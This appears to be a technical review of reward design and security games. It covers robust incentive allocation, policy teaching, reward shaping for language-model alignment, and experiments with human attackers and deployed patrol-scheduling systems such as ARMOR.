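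An optimal interior-point allocation exists exactly when the designer can reach the optimistic payoff without spending the whole budget. The designer can then divide some of the remaining budget equally among the chosen states, which raises the agent's payoff from each policy in proportion to its visits to those states. Because the designer also earns from those visits, this breaks ties in the designer's favor. If reaching the optimistic payoff always takes the whole budget, no allocation can guarantee that payoff.

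The designer also gets the full payoff if the agent misreads the added rewards, as long as the errors total less than the slack. If the agent optimizes imperfectly, the designer's payoff depends on the margin b, the difference in the agent's total payoff between the best policy and the best deterministic policy that is not optimal. If the agent's average loss is at most ε, the designer keeps at least a share 1 − ε/b of the best payoff. With a reward of 1.2 on the square, b is 0.2, so an agent that loses up to 0.1 on average may take the wrong route half the time. This is the same calculation as for the randomizing agent in the bonus problem.

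Wu and colleagues find the allocation with the most slack by first computing the designer's best payoff and then solving a mixed-integer linear program. Because the region is convex, they need to check only the cases in which the agent misreads a single reward upward or downward by the full amount, instead of the infinitely many possible misreadings of a given size. With two rewarded states, there are four conditions to check. The integer variables encode which actions the agent may take as part of a best response. On a laptop, each of the 10 to 20 rounds of the search took between 0.2 seconds and about six minutes.

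The program selects only from allocations that give the designer the highest payoff. So it would select a payoff of 1 with a slack of 0.01 over a payoff of 0.95 with a slack of 1, whereas a robust Stackelberg designer would accept the lower payoff if ε were large enough.

### Errors at every step

Wu and colleagues also consider an agent that maximizes its total reward plus τ times the total entropy of its choices. In each state, this agent follows quantal response with λ = 1/τ. An action's payoff is then its immediate reward, plus the reward the agent expects later, plus τ times the expected entropy of its later choices.

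The number of routes to a goal affects how often the agent reaches it. If moves are deterministic and the agent does not discount, the probability of a route is proportional to exp(total reward / τ). With 1.2 on the square and τ = 0.1, the agent is about 7.4 times as likely to take a given route to the second goal as a given route to the first. If there were eight equally good routes to the first goal and only one to the second, it would reach the first slightly more often. The designer therefore needs a larger reward margin when there are many ways to do the wrong thing.

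For an optimal interior-point allocation, Wu and colleagues prove that the designer keeps at least this share of the best payoff:

1 − 2τ log(number of actions) / (b(1 − γ))

The entropy bound from the first section applies to each choice, so the total over the whole sequence is at most the log of the number of actions divided by 1 − γ. Multiplying by τ limits how much reward the agent will give up for randomness, and dividing by b limits how often it can follow a policy that is not optimal. With five actions, γ = 0.9 and b = 1, the bound guarantees 68% of the best payoff at τ = 0.01 and 97% at τ = 0.001. (The factor of 2 is unnecessary, since entropy is never negative. Without it, the first figure rises to 84%.)

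The guarantee weakens quickly as the horizon lengthens. At γ = 0.99 it is worthless for τ = 0.01 and falls to 68% for τ = 0.001. Long horizons make errors more damaging, but much less than the bound suggests. Suppose an agent makes 100 separate decisions, each with a margin of 1 in favor of the wanted action, and a single shortcut ruins the result. At λ = 5 the agent takes the shortcut 0.7% of the time at each decision, so it avoids shortcuts throughout the sequence only about half the time. Raising the margin to 1.84 increases that to 99%. The argument behind the bound, with 100 steps in place of 1/(1 − γ), would require a margin of about 2,800 to guarantee 99%. The requirement is so large because the bound includes the entropy the agent could gain over the whole sequence but the reward it would lose from only one mistake. In this example, the margin actually needed grows only with the logarithm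 of the number of steps.

### Simulated attackers

Wu and colleagues tested their allocations on two grids and an attack graph, which maps the steps an intruder takes through a network. In the grids, the attacker moves in the intended direction 80% of the time and otherwise slips sideways. Real targets are worth 1 to the attacker, and the defender has a budget of 4 to make fake ones attractive.

The standard allocation is whichever optimal solution the solver returns when ties break in the defender's favor. The "near-tie" columns show the defender's payoff if the attacker chooses the response that is worst for the defender among those that lower the attacker's own payoff by a millionth or less.

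| Test | Best payoff, perfect attacker | Near-tie, standard | Near-tie, interior | τ = 0.01, standard | τ = 0.01, interior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six-by-six grid | 0.433 | 0.396 | 0.432 | 0.335 | 0.429 |
| Ten-by-ten grid | 0.495 | 0.494 | 0.495 | 0.484 | 0.489 |
| Attack graph | 0.655 | 0.248 | 0.655 | 0.446 | 0.655 |

In the six-by-six grid, the standard allocation places 1.95 and 1.77 on the fake targets, and the interior allocation places similar amounts, 2.12 and 1.87. But if the attacker tolerates a loss of 0.001, the standard allocation guarantees only 0.107, compared with 0.379 for the interior one.

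The gap is largest on the attack graph, where it is also easiest to explain. The interior allocation spends the whole budget of 4, while the standard allocation spends only 1.22, because the solver has then reached the best payoff and spending more would not improve it. A defender who spent the rest in any sensible way would probably recover much of the difference, so the result is better evidence for using the whole budget than for the particular algorithm.

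At τ = 0.1, the defender earns almost nothing in the six-by-six grid with either allocation, and even a defender who knows τ gets only 0.0013. This is probably because the attacker finds wandering more rewarding than heading for a target. With four moves, the entropy term is worth up to 0.14 per step, or about 2.8 in total at γ = 0.95, which is more than any target in the grid is worth. In the ten-by-ten grid, a defender who knows τ can earn 0.194, while the interior allocation earns 0.001. So the interior allocation works nearly as well as a plan tuned to the attacker's errors when those errors are small, but can earn almost nothing when they are large, even where a tuned plan does much better.

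### Teaching a policy by a set margin

Wu and colleagues fix the budget and look for the largest margin. Researchers who study policy teaching instead fix the margin and look for the smallest change to the rewards that achieves it.

In *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) require a target policy to beat every other deterministic policy by at least ε in average reward per step. They prove that the designer needs to compare the target only with its neighbors, the policies that differ from it in a single state. For the six-by-six grid with four moves, that reduces 5 × 10²¹ comparisons to 108. If the designer changes only the rewards, not the transitions, the problem is convex and easy to solve. The proof assumes that every policy visits every state at least occasionally.

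A per-step margin of ε also removes the horizon from Wu and colleagues' bound. The total margin b is ε/(1 − γ), so the guaranteed share becomes 1 − 2τ log(number of actions)/ε, whatever the discount factor. However, the designer needs larger reward differences in rarely visited states, because mistakes there have little effect on the average. If the agent visits a state 1% of the time, a per-step margin of 0.1 requires a reward difference of 10 in that state.

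The margin ε also limits the mistakes of an agent that is still learning. Rakhsha and colleagues show that the share of steps on which the agent departs from the target is at most roughly its average regret divided by ε, so doubling the margin halves the limit. They also recommend changing only the rewards for unwanted actions. The designer then alters a reward only when the agent errs, and the average change falls toward zero as the agent learns. In the bonus problem, this would mean penalizing the shortcut instead of adding a reward for task A, but the penalty works only if the designer can detect the shortcut.

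Designers often want only to rule out certain actions, not to induce a particular policy. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022), the designer changes the rewards so that every ε-optimal deterministic policy avoids the forbidden actions in the states it visits. Subject to that requirement, the designer minimizes the size of the reward change plus a weighted loss of performance under the original rewards.

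If the agent's actions do not affect which states come next, the best solution is to lower the most attractive unwanted rewards in each state to a common level and raise the best permitted one above it. Suppose the shortcut has a reward of 2, task A has a reward of 0, and the designer wants A's reward to be higher by a margin of 1. Raising the reward for A to 3 is a change of size 3. Lowering the shortcut's reward to 0.5 and raising A's to 1.5 gives the same margin with a change of size 2.1, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

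The problem is NP-hard in general, even if the designer accepts an objective value that exceeds the minimum by a factor close to the square root of the number of state-action pairs. Forcing one chosen policy is easy, but exponentially many policies may avoid the forbidden actions, and the designer has to find one with a low objective value. Banihashem and colleagues therefore use a local search that starts from the best-performing permitted policy and changes it one state at a time, whenever a change lowers the objective value.

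They compared the search with two simpler methods in small grids, at ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. Lower numbers are better.

| Grid | Best-performing permitted policy | Policy chosen for low cost alone | Local search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid a cliff edge | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Avoid an action that an intruder could hijack | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| Keep off the grass | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

In the second grid, the goals are worth 50, 10 and 5, and the designer forbids the step to the goal worth 50. The best permitted policy leads to the goal worth 10, but its route passes close to the forbidden goal, and keeping the agent from taking the forbidden step requires a large change in reward. The search instead selects a policy that leads to the goal worth 5. As in the bonus problem, the need for a margin can change which behavior the designer should aim for.

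### Language models and a soft response

A language model also acts over many steps. Its state is the text so far, its action is the next token, and the reward usually arrives only when the response is complete. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, study what reward a designer should set for a model that incurs the penalty β for departing from a reference policy. They assume the designer has a reward model that captures the user's utility, and show that the designer should not use it unchanged as the reward.

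In one example, the reference policy answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning response at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the designer uses those values as rewards with β = 1, the tuned model gives the neutral response only 23% of the time, and the user's average utility is 1.23. With rewards of 0 and 3, the model gives the neutral response 69% of the time, and average utility rises to 1.69. Exaggerating the user's preference in the rewards helps because it offsets the reference policy's bias.

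A very large reward would move the model even further, but Wang and colleagues want to keep it near the reference policy to avoid incoherent text and reward hacking. They therefore require every reward to lie between 0 and B. The best reward under this limit follows from how the user's average utility responds to a small increase in the reward for one response y:

(probability of y) × (utility of y − average utility) / β

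The increase helps if y is better than average and hurts if it is worse. So the designer should give the full B to every response above a threshold and nothing to those below. The threshold must equal the average utility that results from these rewards. In the political example with B = 3, the threshold is 1.69, and the rewards of 0 and 3 are optimal.

The limit also affects how selective the designer should be. Suppose three responses have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and the reference policy gives them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. With β = 1 and B = 1, the designer can achieve an average utility of at most 0.81, so the middle response, with a utility of 1, should get the full reward. With B = 3, the designer can achieve an average of 1.48, so the middle response should get no reward.

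Wang and colleagues estimate the threshold for each prompt from a small sample of responses. They replace the jump with a smooth curve, since a small error in a score near the threshold could otherwise switch the reward from 0 to B.

They tested the method on two open models with about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct, using two public sets of prompts. They used the reward to steer the choice of tokens as the models generated text, without retraining them. ARGS scores candidate tokens directly with the reward model, while controlled decoding uses a separate network trained to predict the final reward. The table gives the average score from the reward model that stood in for the user.

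| Model, prompts and method | No steering | Original reward | Best other shaping | Threshold shaping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, HH-RLHF, ARGS | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.24 | 3.33 |
| Qwen, HH-RLHF, controlled decoding | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.17 | 3.23 |
| Qwen, SHP, ARGS | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.15 | 3.40 |
| Qwen, SHP, controlled decoding | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.09 | 3.37 |
| Llama, HH-RLHF, ARGS | −0.24 | 1.87 | 1.84 | 2.04 |
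| Llama, SHP, ARGS | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.20 | 3.29 |

Threshold shaping scored highest in every row, though most of the improvement over the unsteered model usually came from steering itself. Controlled decoding did not improve Llama even with the original reward, so Wang and colleagues left out those comparisons. Adding random noise to the reward during steering barely changed the two scores they reported. One fell from 3.33 to 3.31, and the other stayed at 3.40. Threshold shaping also beat its rivals on a 27-billion-parameter model, scoring −6.31 against −6.80 for the original reward.

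On average, GPT-4 judged the new responses to be as good as or better than those from the original reward 67% of the time. Because this figure includes ties, two identical methods would score above 50%. Wang and colleagues do not report how many comparisons were ties, which makes the result harder to interpret.

The theorem also assumes a model that samples whole responses according to the soft formula, but the systems in the experiments picked the highest-scoring token at each step, using an estimate of the final reward. The results show that the threshold reward is useful beyond the theorem's assumptions, but the experiments did not test whether the formula predicts how language models respond to a reward.

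### When the designer aims at the wrong behavior

These methods protect the designer against the agent's mistakes, but they assume the designer's goal is right. If the goal is wrong, a larger margin makes the agent pursue it more reliably. In the bonus problem, suppose task A turns out to cost the designer 5 instead of earning 10. At a bonus of 2, an agent with λ = 1 does A half the time, and the designer loses 3.5 on average. With the bonus of 3.67 that seemed optimal, the agent does A 84% of the time and the designer loses 7.3.

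The same reversal can happen in the political example. Suppose the user values the left-leaning answer at 2 and the neutral one at 1, but the reward model has this preference backward. The untuned model gives the user a utility of 1.9. Using the mistaken values as rewards lowers this to 1.77, and the optimal shaping lowers it to 1.31 because it counteracts the pull toward the reference policy, which had been limiting the damage. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their framework assumes a reward model that reflects human values.

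Steering with one reward model and scoring with another partly tests what happens when the reward model is wrong. With Skywork-Qwen steering and UltraRM scoring, threshold shaping improved on the original reward by only 0.06, from −4.58 to −4.52. These two models disagreed on 40% of pairs of responses and picked the same best response out of ten for only 20% of prompts. In a second test, with UltraRM steering and Skywork-Llama scoring, the models disagreed on 31% of pairs and the gain was 0.31. The scoring scales differ, so the gains are not strictly comparable, but they are consistent with Wang and colleagues' explanation that shaping helps less when the two models' preferences differ more.

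A designer can also have the right goal but be able to reward only something related to it. Wu and colleagues give an example in which the designer wants the agent to pass through one square but can place a reward only on another. Two routes lead to the rewarded square, and only one passes through the square the designer cares about. Every positive reward is well inside the region where both routes are optimal, yet the designer may earn 0 because the agent may take the other route. For goals of this kind, the designer needs slack in the agent's whole reward function, including the rewards the designer cannot change. Wu and colleagues leave open exactly when a solution with this slack exists.

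A margin is not evidence that the target policy is good. Rakhsha and colleagues developed their theory to describe an attacker who corrupts the rewards during training until the agent prefers whatever policy the attacker chose, and their theorems apply whether that policy is helpful or harmful.

Banihashem and colleagues' approach requires less certainty about the goal. A designer who knows only that certain actions are unsafe can forbid those and otherwise change the rewards as little as possible. This limits the harm from being wrong about the best policy, but it doesn't protect against harmful actions the designer failed to forbid.

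## Experiments with human attackers

The proofs so far assume that an agent errs in a particular way. Security researchers have tested such assumptions on people by paying volunteers to attack simulated airports, parks and metro systems and comparing how well different defense schedules worked.

Most of the experiments use Yang and colleagues' airport game, in which three guards protect eight gates. Subjects see each gate's reward, penalty and coverage probability and pick one gate to attack. For each payoff structure (a set of rewards and penalties), the researchers compute several guard schedules, each by a different method, and show them all to the same people. They score each schedule by the defender's expected payoff at the gates people chose, so the guards' random placement does not affect the comparison.

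The subjects come from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Yang and colleagues paid subjects 50 cents for taking part in their main experiment, plus one cent for each point won. They shuffled the order of the games and withheld the results until the end, so that nobody could learn from one game to the next.

### A hard cutoff against a smooth curve

*Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) introduced COBRA, which applies the robust approach by planning for the ε-optimal choice that is worst for the defender. It also allows for anchoring, a bias that pulls people's estimates of coverage toward an even spread over the gates. Against human subjects, COBRA earned the defender significantly more than the strong Stackelberg schedule.

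COBRA's first serious rival was BRQR ("best response to quantal response"), which computes the best schedule against a quantal-response attacker. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues tested both on 40 subjects and seven payoff structures in *Improved Computational Models of Human Behavior in Security Games* (2011), and reported that their new methods did better than COBRA.

Yang and colleagues then repeated the contest with at least 80 people for every combination of schedule and payoffs. They used a λ of either 0.76, fitted to the data from the COBRA experiments, or 0.55, fitted to 80 subjects of their own. With either value, BRQR earned more than COBRA in five of the seven payoff structures and about the same in the other two, although with λ at 0.76 one of the five wins is significant only at the 10% level. BRQR also beat the maximin schedule in all seven structures and the strong Stackelberg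 schedule in six.

COBRA lost mainly because of its hard cutoff. In one structure, a gate offered the attacker a reward of only 1 and a penalty of 10, while the defender would lose 6 if an attack there succeeded. The gate fell outside COBRA's tolerance of 2.9, so COBRA left it unguarded. About 14% of the subjects attacked it, taking a certain gain of 1 over a gamble with a better average. BRQR guarded the same gate 16% of the time, and only 2% of subjects attacked it. A quantal model gives every gate some chance of attack, so the defender still considers gates that a rational attacker would avoid.

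Across the main experiment, 35% of choices fell outside COBRA's tolerance, ε, even though ε was between 2 and 2.9 when payoffs ranged from about −10 to 10. The strong Stackelberg model did worse, since only a third of subjects chose the gate it predicted. A designer could raise ε until it covered nearly everyone, but the guarantee would then be close to that of a plan for an attacker who might do anything.

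Yang and colleagues also found that people were drawn to the gate with the least coverage, regardless of its payoff, a systematic error that plain quantal response does not capture. After adding a separate term for that gate, they estimated that people were about twice as likely to choose it as its expected payoff alone would predict. They then compared schedules with and without this term on four new payoff structures. In the two where an attack on the least-guarded gate would cause the defender a large loss, more than 10% of subjects attacked that gate under BRQR, which lacks the term, and none did under the schedule that includes it.

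### Limiting the defender's loss

Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2012), went back to the robust approach but dropped the cutoff. Their method, MATCH, lets the defender lose more from larger mistakes by the attacker, as long as its loss stays in proportion. For every target that is not permanently guarded, the schedule must satisfy

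β × (attacker's best payoff − attacker's payoff there) ≥ defender's planned payoff − defender's payoff there

The planned payoff is what the defender gets if the attacker makes no mistake. With β = 2, a mistake that reduces the attacker's payoff by 1 can reduce the defender's by at most 2. MATCH picks the schedule with the highest planned payoff among those that meet this condition.

In the bonus problem, the agent loses x − 2 by taking the shortcut and the designer loses 10 − x, so the condition is

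β × (x − 2) ≥ 10 − x

For β = 1, the lowest bonus that satisfies the constraint is 6, which leaves the designer 4. For β = 4, the bonus is 3.6 and the designer keeps 6.4. As β grows, the bonus falls toward 2 and the plan approaches the strong Stackelberg plan. At β = 0, the designer accepts no loss from the agent's mistakes, and MATCH gives the same worst-case guarantee as maximin.

The condition also protects the designer against an agent whose errors are small only on average. Suppose the designer loses at most β times what the agent loses from each mistake. If the agent loses ε on average, the designer then loses at most βε on average. For ε = 0.1, the best β in the bonus problem is about 7.9, which gives the same bonus (2.89) and guarantee (6.31) as the earlier plan for a randomizing agent. A β of 1 is best only if the agent may lose as much as 2 on average, which at a bonus of 6 means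 taking the shortcut half the time.

So β is another number that the designer has to choose, and its meaning depends on the units of the two sides' payoffs. In the airport game, both sides' payoffs run over similar ranges, which makes β = 1 a natural starting point. But in the bonus problem, against a quantal agent with λ = 1, the designer earns only 3.93 with β = 1, compared with 5.32 with β = 4, which is almost exactly the quantal optimum.

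Pita and colleagues compared MATCH and BRQR on a much larger scale, with 363 subjects playing 8,823 games. They paid 15 cents a point for a small sample of each person's games, and excluded anyone who missed the obvious choice in two trivial games. MATCH kept β = 1 throughout. On Yang and colleagues' four payoff structures, the two methods produced similar schedules, and MATCH did significantly better on two. The researchers then generated 1,000 structures and selected 100 for which the methods' schedules ranged from nearly identical to very different. With λ at 0.75, BRQR did significantly better on 6 of these and MATCH on 42, while the other 52 showed no significant difference. If the methods were equally good, a hundred tests at the 5% level would produce about five significant differences by chance, which may account for BRQR's 6 wins but not MATCH's 42.

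A goodness-of-fit test suggests why. In 83 of the 100 structures, the gates people chose could not plausibly have come from the probabilities that quantal response predicted.

| Quantal prediction | MATCH won | No clear difference | BRQR won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rejected by the test | 40 | 40 | 3 |
| Not rejected | 2 | 12 | 3 |

The two methods did equally well where the quantal formula described people acceptably, and nearly all of MATCH's advantage came from structures where the formula was wrong. Pita and colleagues take the second row as a sign that even a decent model of the attacker may not be enough, but that conclusion seems stronger than the results support.

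BRQR might have lost because of a poor value of λ, so the researchers refitted λ separately for 15 of the 42 structures that MATCH had won. The new values ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, with a median of 0.48. In a rematch with 41 new subjects, MATCH won eight structures and the other seven showed no clear difference. The test rejected quantal response in all 15. Because BRQR had already done badly on these structures, the rematch is weak evidence of how it would do elsewhere after refitting. The spread in λ is still informative, because a person with a λ of 0.01 would choose almost at random, and it is hard to believe that the same kind of subject did that in one structure and chose carefully in another. More likely, expected payoff was the wrong measure of what attracted them.

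### Replacing expected payoff

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (2013), kept the quantal formula and changed what goes into it. In their model, subjective utility quantal response (SUQR), the attacker scores each gate by a weighted sum of the numbers on the screen:

w₁ × coverage + w₂ × reward + w₃ × penalty

Multiplying a probability by a payoff is hard to do in one's head, and the researchers suggest that people use a simpler rule of this kind. From 33 people who had played ten games in the MATCH study, they estimated weights of −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15. (The penalty is a negative number, so a positive weight means that a larger penalty puts people off.)

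With these weights, cutting a gate's coverage by ten percentage points attracts attackers as much as raising its reward by 2.7 points or lowering its penalty by 6.6. Penalties matter much less than they do in expected payoff, so a defender gains little by threatening a heavier one. The same cut in coverage also has equal weight at every gate, whereas it raises an attacker's expected payoff by 1.1 at a gate with a reward of 8 and a penalty of 3, but by only 0.2 at a gate where both are 1.

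SUQR passed the goodness-of-fit test in 51% of the 100 payoff structures from the MATCH study, compared with 8% for plain quantal response. A version that also included the defender's payoffs, which subjects could see, passed in 44%. The comparison favors SUQR somewhat, because its weights came from games in the same study, while plain quantal response's λ came from an older study. (Pita and colleagues had found a higher pass rate for plain quantal response, 17%, using nearly the same λ.) But the failed rematch suggests that a new λ would not have eliminated a difference this large.

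In the study, 547 subjects played 11,102 games. Nguyen and colleagues chose 22 payoff structures on which the competing methods gave clearly different schedules, and compared MATCH with a defender that plans for SUQR attackers. They also improved MATCH by measuring the attacker's loss in subjective utility, tuning β, or both.

| Subjects and game | MATCH version | SUQR defender won | No clear difference | MATCH won |
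| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online workers, 8 gates | Original, β = 1 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Online workers, 8 gates | Subjective utility | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| Online workers, 8 gates | Tuned β | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| Online workers, 8 gates | Both | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 gates | Original, β = 1 | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets | Original, β = 1 | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, SUQR refitted | Original, β = 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

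The first row reverses the previous year's result. Nguyen and colleagues conclude "emphatically" that modeling the attacker is worthwhile. The results in that row support their conclusion, although the SUQR defender's advantage was less than 0.4 points in eight of the 22 structures.

The fourth row complicates that conclusion, because when MATCH has the same utility function and a tuned β, the score is 5 to 3, too close to call a winner. To tune β, the researchers computed a MATCH schedule for each of 100 values between 0 and 5 and kept the one that did best against a simulated SUQR attacker. The improved MATCH is therefore a hybrid, since a statistical model determines how strict its robust constraint is. Most of the gap between the two approaches in the first row came from knowledge of what people respond to, which a robust planner can also use.

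### Experts and a larger game

Online workers playing for cents may not represent determined attackers well. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recruited current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit, and averaged each result over 27 of them. These experts earned a higher expected payoff than the online workers in 34 of 44 games, though the difference was statistically significant in only nine.

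Fitting plain quantal response to both groups gives a λ of 0.91 for the experts and 0.77 for the workers. If one gate is worth a point more than another, the experts choose it 2.5 times as often and the workers 2.2 times as often. Training and experience made only a small difference, and the experts remained far from perfect responders. Against the experts, the SUQR schedule earned more than the strong Stackelberg schedule in all 22 structures, and significantly more in 19.

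The SUQR defender's lead over MATCH was much smaller here, at 6 to 3 counting only statistically significant differences. Counting all differences, each method was ahead in half the structures. The defender was still using weights fitted to online workers. When the researchers refitted them to the experts' choices, the weight on the penalty rose from 0.15 to 0.35, so the experts cared more than the online workers about what they stood to lose. The researchers could not test a schedule based on the new weights because the experts' time was limited.

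They could do so in the other new setting, a game with 24 targets and nine guards. With the old weights, the SUQR defender led 8 to 3. Refitting on 388 choices from the larger game changed the weight on coverage from −9.85 to −15.29, and the lead grew to 11 to 1. MATCH had no comparable update, because its β stayed at 1. The result shows that fresh data helps a model, but not how much the same data would have helped a robust planner.

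### Attackers who come back

Choices in the airport game are independent of each other, but poachers and thieves return and remember what happened last time. In *A Game of Thrones* (2015), Kar, Fang and colleagues had people play poachers in a park of 25 cells guarded by nine rangers. The game had five rounds, which took a little over two weeks on average. About 38 people completed all five against each method of scheduling the rangers. The first schedule was always maximin because there was no data yet. After each round, the researchers refitted their models to the choices so far and computed a new schedule.

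The first fit of SUQR gave coverage a positive weight, which implied that poachers preferred cells with more ranger coverage. This was wrong, because the players had avoided heavily guarded cells and attacked those with low to moderate coverage. Kar and colleagues prove that the best schedule against attackers with a positive weight on coverage uses no randomness, so the rangers guard the same cells every day and leave the others open.

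The researchers traced the error to SUQR's assumption that people take probabilities at face value, and added a curve that lets perceived coverage differ from actual coverage. In one fit, players treated 25% coverage as about 17% and 75% coverage as about 87%. This is the opposite of the pattern in prospect theory, the best-known account of how people judge risks, where people exaggerate small probabilities and play down large ones.

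The maximin schedule may also have contributed to the error. It gives more coverage to cells with more animals, so in a model fitted to the first round, an attraction to animals can easily appear as an attraction to guards. Even with more players, the defender has to vary the coverage to distinguish the two.

Even with the curve, SUQR did badly at first. In the second round, all the existing models earned the defender significantly less than repeating maximin. On one map, SUQR with the curve scored −5.26 and maximin −0.18. On another, it overtook maximin in the third round but needed all five rounds to make up its early loss. A version that planned for the worst of several fitted models also did worse than maximin in the second round. Planning for the worst case helps only if one of the models predicts what the attacker will do, and these were all fitted to the same narrow data.

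Players also changed their behavior in response to their own results. After a successful attack, 75% chose a similar cell in the next round, compared with 52% after a failure. Kar and colleagues included this effect in a new model, SHARP, which raises the appeal of the kinds of cells where attacks have succeeded and lowers it where they have failed. For kinds of cells that players have not yet seen, SHARP bases the adjustment on the five most similar kinds. It gives these adjustments only a quarter of their full weight after the first round. In the second round on the map where SUQR had scored −5.26, SHARP scored −0.10, slightly better than maximin, and it stayed ahead of the other models throughout. Each method faced a different group of players, so differences between the groups could explain part of the gap between any two methods.

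Opportunistic crime gives people even less reason to plan. In *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* (2015), Abbasi, Short and colleagues had 167 people collect stars from six metro stations while two officers patrolled. Players who met an officer lost only the stars at that station. The fitted λ was 0.36, and plain quantal response predicted players' moves only 5% more accurately than the assumption of perfect rationality. The best of the ten models, which combined SUQR with curves for probabilities and gains, reduced the error by 17%. Its fit suggested that players underrated small probabilities, as in the poaching game.

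A single λ can also hide large differences between people. *Adversaries Wising Up* (Abbasi, Ben-Asher and colleagues, 2016) reports a follow-up with the same metro system. The researchers gave 191 people at least 50 moves each and grouped them by how often they changed stations. λ was 1.28 for those who mostly stayed put, 0.69 for the middle group, 0.07 for those who moved constantly, and 0.41 for everyone together. Part of this difference comes from measuring payoff per unit of time. Travel takes time, so players who move often tend to look less rational.

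Still, a mixed population responds differently from a uniform one. Suppose the agents in the bonus problem came in equal numbers from these three groups, each with its own value of λ. At a bonus of 8, a designer who used the pooled value of 0.41 would expect 8% of the agents to take the shortcut. In fact 14% would, almost all of them from the most erratic third, who barely respond to the bonus. Increasing the margin soon has little further effect on such a population, because the agents it could persuade are already doing task A.

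The players also improved with practice. The fitted λ rose over the 50 moves as more players settled on the most profitable station. A designer who fits λ to early behavior will therefore underestimate how well the agent chooses later. In the bonus problem this mostly means overpaying, but a defender who relies on attackers' mistakes could lose much more as those mistakes disappear.

### What decided the contests

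The quantal formula lost to MATCH by 42 to 6 when it used expected payoff and won by 13 to 1 when it used a weighted sum of visible features. The two scores come from different payoff structures, but they suggest that knowing what attracted people mattered more than the choice between robust and statistical planning. Data also mattered. SUQR's lead grew after refitting in the 24-target game, while in the park, models with only one round of data did worse than a schedule that used none.

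For a designer, this favors starting with a robust plan, varying the incentive enough to see how agents respond, and switching to a fitted model once it can predict choices that were not used to fit it. The experiments did not directly compare that sequence with a robust method that also learns from each round.

The contests share some weaknesses. Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California co-authored every study here, and each new method won when its designers first tested it. They chose the payoff structures, the rival method's settings and which parameters to refit. But the group repeatedly published results in which its own earlier methods lost, so simple partisanship is unlikely to explain the wins.

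The stakes were also small. In the experiment that established BRQR, subjects lost one cent on average when they chose a gate worth one point less than the best one, and they spent about 40 seconds on each game. The fitted values of λ describe how carefully people choose when the stakes are this low. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers are a different population in different conditions, and suggest treating their parameters as starting values to adjust over time.

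The subjects see the exact coverage and payoffs on screen, while real attackers have to estimate them. The experiments therefore measure how people weigh known numbers, and leave out most of the misperception that a tolerance ε is best suited to cover.

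## Evidence from security systems in use

Since 2007, several US security agencies have scheduled patrols with security-game software, most of it developed by Milind Tambe's group at the University of Southern California. Wildlife rangers in Africa and Asia have since tested related tools. The systems make different assumptions about the attacker, and the quality of the evidence varies widely from system to system.

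| System | User | Attacker model | Main field evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARMOR | Los Angeles airport police, from 2007 | Best response, several attacker types | Offenses found at checkpoints |
| IRIS | US air marshals, from 2009 | Best response | Unpublished internal review |
| PROTECT | US Coast Guard in Boston, from 2011 | Quantal response, λ = 1.5 | Patrol records and mock attackers |
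| TRUSTS | Sheriff's deputies on Los Angeles trains, from 2012 | Best response | Controlled comparison with random patrols |
| PAWS | Park rangers in Uganda and Cambodia | Models fitted to past poaching | Tests of predicted snare locations |

### Airports and air marshals

The ARMOR software chooses where to put vehicle checkpoints on the roads into Los Angeles airport and which terminals to patrol with bomb-sniffing dogs. In the model that Pita, Jain and colleagues describe in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, the police may face several types of attacker, each with its own payoffs. Every type observes the police strategy and then attacks the target with the highest payoff for it, or stays away. The software computes the best random strategy against this mix of attackers and draws each day's schedule from it. The largest game, used to schedule the dog patrols, had 784 possible police actions.

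The developers first compared ARMOR with a schedule that chooses among all assignments with equal probability. On one Friday, six dogs assigned this way gave the police an expected payoff of −1.47, while three dogs scheduled by ARMOR gave 1.37. But both figures depend on the assumption that attackers have the payoffs in ARMOR's model and respond to them perfectly. Under that assumption, ARMOR's schedule is the best possible for a given number of dogs, so it could not have done worse than the random schedule with the same number. ARMOR did better with half as many dogs, so the police gain a lot by weighting targets if the model is right.

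Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) tested one of those assumptions, that attackers break ties in the police's favor, in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*. They recalculated the payoffs for the dog patrols with attackers who broke ties at random or against the police, and found little change. This is reassuring, given how much ties hurt the defender in some of the earlier examples. One possible explanation is that the two sides' payoffs at the airport are close to opposites, so targets that are equally good for the attacker are about equally bad for the police. The test covered only exact ties, so it provides little evidence about attackers who make small mistakes.

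Field results are harder to interpret. Police records list 4 drug-related offenses at the checkpoints in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008, its first full year. But Taylor and colleagues report that the police also changed how they ran checkpoints. Before, they ran one a day, kept it in place all day and followed a fixed sequence of locations. Later, with a bigger budget, they ran several and moved them during the day. More checkpoints would have found more offenses under almost any schedule.

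The offenses are also a poor stand-in for attacks. In January 2009, police found firearms in seven stops at the checkpoints. Three of the seven led to no arrest, and people who carry guns in their cars are not necessarily planning to attack an airport. Taylor and colleagues still took the stops as an encouraging sign that the police were catching potential attackers. Pita and colleagues were more cautious, noting that the arrests did not come from a controlled experiment.

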